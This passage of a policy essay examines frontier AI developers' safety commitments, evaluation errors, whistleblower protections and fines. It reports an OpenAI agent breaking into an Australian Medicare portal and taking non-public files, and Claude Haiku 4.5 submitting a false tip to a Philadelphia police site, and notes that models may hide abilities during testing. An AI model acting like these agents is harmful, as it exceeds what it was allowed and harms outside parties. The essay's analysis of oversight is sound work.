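Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have pushed governments to act, while a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying Anthropic's new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they thought little had been lost, and they prefer an honest policy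 to a promise the company would break.

That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but accepting it means accepting that the original promise was not credible. Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was, and its statement to the British government gives them good reason to. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Dario Amodei's proposals later that year partly met this standard, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October moved away from it.

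A binding promise can take rivals into account. A developer could agree to halt after a failed evaluation unless an independent body found that a competitor was selling an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The developer would not have to give up business when halting would do no good, and its management could not grant the exception itself. The body would need confidential information about several companies, and they might refuse to provide it. Rules that apply to every developer avoid this difficulty, but a conditional promise could be in place much sooner.

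### When the tests are wrong

The second argument, which applies even to a developer with no rivals, is that an automatic halt after a failed evaluation is only as reliable as the evaluation itself. Tests of frontier models can raise false alarms or miss real dangers.

False alarms are a particular problem when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the safe ones.

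| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All models | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the test's 108 alarms, 99 are false, even though the test sounds accurate. A rule that automatically halted every flagged model would stop eleven safe models for each dangerous one, and would still let one dangerous model through. After a few expensive mistakes, developers and politicians might stop taking the rule seriously.

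Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that real tests are harder to interpret than this. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had responded to the uncertainty in May 2025 by adding safeguards as a precaution, which was much less disruptive than a halt.

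Missing a dangerous ability can be worse than raising a false alarm, because nobody knows that anything has gone wrong. For example, the 2023 RSP pointed out that a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse during the test, so the testers record that it lacks an ability it has. An attacker who gets past the refusals can then use that ability.

Anthropic originally built in a safety margin to guard against misses. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It designed its tests to give a warning when a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and it promised to test again after every fourfold increase. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the fixed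 margin in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be, but uncertainty about a test is usually a reason for a larger margin.

The best reply to the false alarms is that a halt can be worthwhile even when most alarms are wrong. In the example, a flagged model has a one in twelve chance of being dangerous. If a halt costs $300 million, it is worthwhile on average when releasing a dangerous model would do more than $3.6 billion of damage, which is modest for a catastrophe. The share of correct alarms would also rise if more models became dangerous as they improved, reaching about 69% if 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous.

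A halt can also be short at first. If developers gave every flagged model a second test with the same error rates, and the errors were independent, they would halt about 10 safe models instead of 99 but miss about two dangerous models instead of one. Errors are rarely independent, so the second test should use a different method, such as a laboratory trial instead of a written exam.

In outline, the 2023 RSP had Anthropic pause training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. If Anthropic found that the test had been too sensitive, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were in place. The pause was automatic, but its length depended on judgement. An outside body could make that judgement just as well, and would be under less pressure to find fault with the test.

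### Reasons not to find out

The third argument is that heavy consequences make developers less eager to look for problems. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a thorough test will uncover a failure, and the chance to find and fix a flaw early makes the test worth $40 million on average. If a failure leads to a halt that costs $300 million, the test has an expected cost of $30 million and is worth running. If the halt costs $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, and the developer is better off not knowing. It could skip the test, run it half-heartedly, set a pass mark the model is sure to clear, or discuss the results only in person.

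Polinsky and Shavell studied a similar problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). A firm has more reason to investigate its products if it can advertise good results and withhold bad ones. If the law makes it disclose everything it learns, it may investigate less. Customers benefit from the disclosures, but they may lose more from the reduced investigation. A compulsory halt should also discourage testing, probably more strongly, since a halt usually costs a firm more than a disclosure. The problem disappears in their model if the firm is strictly liable, because it then pays for the harm whether or not it has disclosed the risk.

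Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have required a long pause. Karnofsky, who works there, says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want it to be in that position.

Karnofsky also thinks the requirements distorted safety work in other ways. The push to protect model weights from theft may have drawn effort away from ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. The goals for the higher levels were so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make small improvements and hope for more time. But he credits the RSP with making Anthropic's biological filters much harder to get past, because that goal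 was difficult but achievable. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but he was also making an admission companies seldom make, that his employer had been under pressure to misjudge its own models.

Lighter consequences may not solve the problem, though. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a model would not cross it merely by preventing a slowdown in progress. By then, crossing the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to pausing in most cases. The threshold may be as hard to define as Anthropic says, but if the revisions were self-serving,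 lighter consequences did not prevent them.

A better remedy is to take the choice about testing away from the developer. The EU already requires tests of models with systemic risk. A law could also specify how hard the testers must try. The May 2025 RSP had a useful standard for this. It called for testing versions of the model without the training that makes them refuse, and for giving testers the kind of resources a realistic attacker would have. An outside evaluator would have to check the testing, because a developer can easily run a required test badly. A duty to keep records would make it riskier for the developer not to write down the results.

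The law can also reduce penalties for developers that report their own failures. In the first deterrence example, with its $5 billion penalty, a developer that discovers a failure after release and stays silent expects to lose $1 billion. If it could instead report the failure, pay a $200 million fine, and repair the model for another $300 million, it would expect to save $500 million. The discount should go only to developers that report promptly and stop selling the model until they have repaired it. Otherwise, a company could go ahead despite a known failure and pay the smaller fine.

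### Holding back without being forced

Opponents of binding commitments can point out that developers sometimes restrict a model without being bound to. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and shared it only with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The RSP's thresholds did not cover hacking, so they did not require this restriction. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

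This is good evidence that a developer will give up some revenue when it can see the danger and expects to have a solution soon. It is also evidence against the idea that companies do only what their written policies require. A binding rule that banned all use of the model might even have led to a worse outcome, because the selected organisations could not have used the model to fix flaws before criminals found them.

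But the restriction was much easier to bear than a full halt. It lasted about two months, let some organisations use the model, and did not stop Anthropic from preparing the next one. Anthropic also had an unusual lead, so customers who wanted the same abilities had few alternatives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

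If the safeguards had taken a year, that lead might have run out after seven months. Anthropic would then have had to hold the model back for another five months while rivals sold something similar. For the highly capable models that Appendix A covers, the promise to delay while in the lead would lapse when the lead ran out.

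## Whether outsiders learn that an evaluation was failed

The public knew why Anthropic was holding back Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic told them. But a developer that plans to release a model despite a failed evaluation has good reason to keep the result secret. If it does, its trustees see no need to replace a director, regulators have nothing to investigate, and its insurer keeps charging the old premium. A court may eventually see the result, but usually only after the model has hurt someone.

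Most of what outsiders know about test results comes from the developer. A new Illinois law should help because it requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). But a model could be on sale for most of a year before the auditors examine it. Embedded evaluators may learn of a failed test much sooner, as long as the developer lets them stay. Only the employees who ran the test always know the result.

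A result is harder to hide when more employees know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if 10 people know and about 87% if 200 do. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report in full could therefore make a failed evaluation much more likely to come out, provided the result is in the report. The real chances are not independent, though, because colleagues own shares in the same company and each may expect somebody else to speak up.

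### What California protects

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers, large or small, from punishing "covered employees" for protected whistleblower reports or using contracts to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for biological dangers probably qualifies, but an engineer who works on making the model faster probably doesn't.

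To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. An employee who is wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. The first ground is unusually useful because it applies even if no one has broken a law.

A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or a body like Anthropic's trust. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because that office receives the developer's own summaries of risk from internal use.

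Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, and they get monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could learn of a hidden result this way, though up to three months late. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the secure channel a step forward but argues that the law's protections fall short overall.

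An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue, recover legal fees after winning, and ask the court to order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. The developer can't suspend that order by appealing. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law offers the employee no reward for reporting.

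Even a successful report may not reach the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals. The attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Confidentiality probably encourages people to report, but it leaves a few officials to decide what happens next.

### What the EU protects

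The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects many more people. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former workers, as well as whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and that the directive covers it.

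The directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. An employee could probably report a developer for relabelling a failed evaluation as a "pilot study" to keep it out of the developer's report to the AI Office.

Whistleblowers can report to their employer, a national authority or an EU body, in any order. Going public is more restricted, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, written for a website about the AI Act. It is mainly for people who have already reported and seen no adequate response, usually within three months, or who reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason.

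The European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting tool, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports and documents in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a developer. Its secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The developer may have replaced its model by then.

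The directive's greatest weakness here is that it protects people from retaliation only if their contract is governed by EU law, as AIWI, a group supporting AI whistleblowers that Koch founded, points out. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but has to rely on anonymity, which may offer little protection if only six people knew the result. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from using a model inside the company.

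### New York and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law, which does not mention AI, provides much of the missing protection. Section 740 protects current and former employees, and many individual contractors, who tell a manager or a public body about a suspected violation of the law. It also protects reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a manager, except in cases such as imminent danger. New York therefore protects more people than SB 53 does.

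No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) showed the bill still in a Senate committee in June 2026. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

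### An engineer finds a result missing

Suppose an engineer helped test the model in the biology example and saw that reworded requests got past its filters. The developer then releases the model with a public report that describes only the tests it passed. In California this probably breaks SB 53's rules on transparency reports.

The table lists who could report the omission with legal protection, assuming the person works in the place named or, for the EU, has a contract governed by EU law.

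| Who reports the missing result | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who tests models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee in an unrelated job | Yes, under an older law | Yes | Yes |
| An individual contractor | No | Usually | Yes |
| A former employee | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone who goes straight to the press | No | No | Only in limited cases |

The older California law is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager. Neither that law nor SB 53 protects contractors, which is a serious omission because developers often bring in outside specialists for dangerous tests. The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

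The engineer may not be sure that the developer did anything wrong, because details of how to get past a biological filter are an obvious thing to redact. But the developer must disclose that it redacted something, so an engineer who finds no mention of a redaction has reasonable cause for suspicion.

If the developer instead uses the model only for research and never releases it, it may have broken no California law, however dangerous the research is, provided that its safety framework allows such use and it sends California an accurate summary of the risk. The engineer could still report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but Section 1102.5 would no longer protect a colleague in an unrelated job. New York would protect them both if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. In the EU, protection would depend on whether the rules cover internal use,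 which is unsettled.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If a federal agency lawfully used a model that had failed its evaluation, and the engineer thought this use might kill thousands, the engineer could not cite that danger as a ground for reporting.

Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, federal securities law also protects its employees if they report that the company has misled investors. A failed evaluation that threatens an important product could well matter to investors. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. This may be a stronger incentive than anything in the AI laws, but securities law would not help if the company told investors the truth and released the model anyway.

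### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can't be dismissed for speaking out, but a company can still put financial pressure on them to stay silent. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

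OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, and the company released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators and required them to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

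Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter that June. They wanted companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links SB 53's protections to concerns that employees of the two companies had raised.

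Some of these demands have since become law. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. In October 2024, Anthropic also added a promise to its RSP not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. But SB 53 does not protect public criticism, so a developer might still be able to pay a departing engineer not to talk to the press. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office that 22 groups back the federal bill, gives restrictive exit and confidentiality agreements as a reason for it.

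### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Nobody has enough cases of hidden AI evaluations to study, but there is good evidence about corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Employees exposed the most, at 17%, followed by the media and industry regulators at 13% each. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC only 7%, although looking for fraud is part of their work.

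In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who spoke up was known, the employee said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries, though other differences between healthcare and those industries may explain some of the gap.

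The study could include only frauds that had been discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, estimates how many stay hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny. The economists compared how much fraud was discovered at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light.

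In the first deterrence example, if outsiders also learned of a third of failed evaluations, the penalty needed to deter a $1 billion gain would rise from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. The share for AI could be higher, since developers employ many people who care about safety, or lower, since no investors lose money when a result is hidden. Timing also matters more than it does for fraud, which investigators can usefully expose years later. A failed evaluation has to come out within weeks if anyone is to stop the release.

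The SEC's whistleblower rewards began with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Koivula and Koch write that the programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties, although the SEC might have uncovered some of those cases without it. Berger and Lee (2022) provide better evidence of the programme's effect in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* They compared companies that first faced such rewards under Dodd-Frank with a control group that was already exposed to state whistleblower reward laws because public pension funds in those states owned their shares. They estimated that the new rewards reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

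Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) found that US enforcement cases over false financial accounts led to larger fines and longer prison sentences when a whistleblower was involved. This may be because insiders' documents make cases easier to prove, or because insiders are more likely to report the worst frauds.

Rewards also attract many unhelpful tips. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. An office with a few dozen staff could easily miss a genuine report about a failed evaluation among thousands of complaints about chatbots.

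California could copy the SEC's rewards, but its penalties are too small for rewards to work well. In the earlier example, a developer that released the biology model and lied about it would owe California at most $2 million, so a 30% reward would be $600,000. An engineer with $10 million in company shares would lose $1 million if the news cut the share price by 10%, and might never work at a leading developer again. The EU AI Act provides no reward, but one would be more persuasive there, because 10% of the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €120 million.

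Regulators could also make missing results easier to notice by having developers send the state a list of planned tests before running them, and later account for every result. Researchers already register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. A dishonest developer could leave a test off the list, but then any record of that test would be evidence of concealment.

### Two slow disclosures in 2026

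In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and took public and non-public files. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that the files held aggregated statistics and that the agent had not reached any individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact relatively minor but the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable.

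Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
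| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it "should have handled our response better". Telling an outsider does little good until the news reaches someone with the power to act, and the Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, and the warning took nine days to get from there to the prime minister's office.

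Anthropic had a similar delay. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and called the delay unacceptable.

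AI law probably did not require either company to tell the victim. Neither incident appears to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's duty to report incidents generally covers only serious harm, and the reports do not go to the victim. Australia's data breach law covers personal information and puts the duty to report on the organisation that held it. The Australian government's taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke any other Australian law and whether current laws are adequate.

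Both incidents happened during a developer's own training or testing, but neither was a failed evaluation, so they are only indirect evidence of how a developer would handle one. Two leading developers each took nearly 12 weeks to notify an outside victim when no law clearly set a deadline. Much of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the breach, which would be less of a problem with a failed evaluation because testers would be looking for the result. The 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email are more relevant. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it, so a similar delay in reporting a failed test could have lasted until after the release.

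A failed evaluation might also stay hidden longer than these incidents did. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police could have found traces in their own records, which gave the companies a reason to disclose the incidents first. If a model fails a test on its developer's computers, outsiders have no such records to check.

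## Whether the penalties exceed the gain from going ahead

Even if everyone learns of a failed evaluation, a developer may release the model if the gain from releasing it exceeds the penalty. In the condition d × e × L ≥ G, statutes limit the fines included in L, and company accounts give some idea of G. Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares.

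### Fines in minutes and days

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Earlier reports had put the quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation; New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
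| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, if the Commission sets the fine in 2026 | About $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, if the Commission sets the fine in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, California's maximum penalty was originally $10 million. Even that equals only 78 minutes of revenue. New York's original $30 million maximum for later violations equals about four hours of revenue.

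The EU's limit of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of average revenue for any company. Anthropic's figures are lower because the limit is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic is growing very fast. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026) and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The 2027 figure in the table assumes that the fourth quarter only matches the third, and that "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law. If so, a slow investigation of a growing company raises the maximum fine.

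Fixed fines weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, barely enough for the main duties in California and New York to apply, would need more than 17 hours to take in $1 million.

### What a 60-day delay would cost

Comparing fines with total revenue overstates what a developer would lose by delaying a new model. It can keep selling its old models in the meantime, and many customers will buy the new one two months later.

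Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, though its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable costs, was 15%. A lost dollar of sales would probably cost it more than 15 cents, because many of its expenses continue when sales fall. Dina reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six infrastructure partners over a decade, and that about 80% of this either can't be cancelled or must be paid regardless of usage. Anthropic could still save some money by letting expensive short-term computing contracts lapse.

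Suppose Anthropic can avoid a 60-day delay by releasing a model that has failed an evaluation. Its normal revenue over 60 days is about $11.1 billion. Assume that the delay would permanently lose 10% of this, after counting sales that come later, and that each lost dollar of revenue reduces profit by 50 cents. The gain from going ahead, G, is then about $554 million. If outsiders learn of half of all failures and the authority acts on 40% of those, as in the earlier examples, the smallest fine that would deter is:

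$554 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = $2.8 billion

This is 15 days of Anthropic's revenue. The same calculation works for a company of any size:

Fine in days of revenue = (days of delay × share of revenue lost × profit lost per dollar) ÷ (d × e)

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Smallest fine that deters | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
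| Original example | $2.8 billion | 15 |
| Most sales are only postponed, so 2% of revenue is lost | $0.6 billion | 3 |
| Every lost dollar of revenue is a lost dollar of profit | $5.5 billion | 30 |
| Outsiders learn of a third of failures, and the authority acts on a tenth of those | $16.6 billion | 90 |
| Outsiders learn of 90% of failures, and the authority acts on 90% of those | $0.7 billion | 4 |
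| The delay lasts a year | $16.9 billion | 91 |

An EU fine of 11 days' revenue would therefore be too small to deter the developer in the original example, but it would be enough if most sales were only postponed or if punishment were very likely. For Anthropic, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion in 2027 would deter only if the overall chance of punishment were at least 37%. The 2026 maximum of $138 million would not deter even if punishment were certain.

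The American fines are far too small to deter developers. A developer that released the model and lied about it might owe California and New York $6 million in total. Even if Anthropic were certain to owe that much, paying it would cost less than a 16-hour delay. The smaller developer with $500 million in revenue would gain about $4 million by avoiding the 60-day delay, so a $1 million fine would not deter it either.

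The 10% loss could easily be too low. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because its models had become weaker relative to its rivals'. The season and other factors may also have slowed growth. But each ten percentage points of growth that quarter was worth about $1.2 billion, so falling behind for even part of a quarter could cost more than $554 million.

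The example also leaves out the value of using a model in research. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. If that is right, a ban on internal use could cost much more than a delay in sales.

Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026, although no fine forced it to. Under the assumptions in the original example, that delay would cost it about $390 million. So developers sometimes halt for reasons other than fines, but a $1 million fine would add almost no incentive.

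### How many violations?

The total fine also depends on how a court counts violations, which neither state's law specifies. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum "per violation" and lists four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

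Suppose Anthropic sold a model for 60 days in breach of its framework and made five misleading statements about it.

| What the court counts | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The release, once | $1 million | $1 million |
| The release and each statement | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each day of sales | $60 million | $178 million |
| Each sale to a large customer | $11.9 billion | $35.7 billion |

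The last row uses the 11,900 customers that each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. This is the only way of counting in the table that would make the fine larger than the $554 million gain.

Courts sometimes count violations this way under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The trial judge had counted individual communications with doctors and patients as separate violations. But a court would probably hesitate to multiply a $1 million fine by thousands, since the US Constitution forbids excessive fines and the developer might have made only one decision to release the model.

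Penalties may be harder to count by the day in New York than in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement but not for breaking a framework. A developer could argue that legislators left it out deliberately.

A daily fine also has to exceed what the developer gains from each day of delay it avoids. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day, but Anthropic gains about $9.2 million a day in the 60-day example, so a court would have to set the fine well above the minimum.

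In the EU, a longer breach can lead to a larger fine, but the 3% limit still applies. Ignoring a withdrawal request is a separate ground for a fine, so the European Commission might be able to fine a developer once for the unsafe release and again for refusing to withdraw the model. The two fines could total about 22 days of revenue.

### When a fine becomes a price

In *Prices and Sanctions*, the law professor Robert Cooter (1984) distinguished a price, which is a payment for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should use prices when they can measure harm accurately, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm well. By that reasoning, releasing a model after a failed evaluation calls for a sanction, because the developer ought to repair the safeguards first and nobody can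 say with much confidence what the harm would be if it didn't.

A fine well below the gain works like a price, at least for a company that considers only money. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a small fine can even make behaviour worse. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then less than $3, for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres almost doubled, and it stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres saw no such increase.

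One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Another is that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. A published maximum of $1 million could similarly reassure a developer. However, the experiment was small and did not test a heavy fine, and companies may not behave like parents. Delaware law forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law for profit, so a board cannot openly treat a fine as a fee.

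A developer would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense, because paying a fine for disobeying the order does not give it permission to continue. An American judge can also keep raising the fine or jail executives for contempt, so the developer cannot work out the maximum penalty in advance. The official seeking the order doesn't have to estimate the developer's gain, which is a great advantage when nobody knows what a few weeks' lead is worth.

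The EU's power is weaker here, because a developer that ignores a request to withdraw a model faces a fine with the same 3% limit. One that expected to earn more than the fine could decide to pay it, although many business customers would hesitate to build on a model that the Commission wanted off the market. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which are fines that grow until a company complies, but sets no rate for them.

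The EU's Digital Services Act does set a rate for daily penalties, of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Copying that rate into the AI Act would be a sensible fix. In the original 60-day example, the developer gains 5% of its revenue for each day it goes ahead, so a daily penalty at the maximum rate would cancel the gain for as long as the penalty applied. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the penalty would have to be based on recent revenue instead of the previous year's.

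### What investors could claim

A publicly traded developer that hides a failed evaluation may lose much more in market value than it would pay in fines. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders about $15 billion.

Shareholders can sue if a company misled them and the price fell when the truth came out. They must normally prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, but claims over false statements in a prospectus are easier to prove. If Anthropic's prospectus contained an important falsehood about safety and the shares fell 10% below the $83 sale price, buyers in the sale could claim up to $8.30 a share. That would total about $6.8 billion for the 825 million shares offered in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), or about $7.9 billion if the underwriting banks used their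 full option to buy more. Anthropic could reduce this amount by showing that something else caused the fall.

It could be hard to prove how much of a fall in a developer's share price came from one test result, because there would be plenty of other possible causes and share prices can swing widely within days. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. They closed at $88.91 the next day.

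Anthropic also gave investors more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including warnings of "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings make it harder for investors to complain that they weren't told AI was dangerous. They protect the company less if they describe a danger as merely possible when it has already happened, since some US courts treat that as misleading.

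### Does a bad reputation cost more than a fine?

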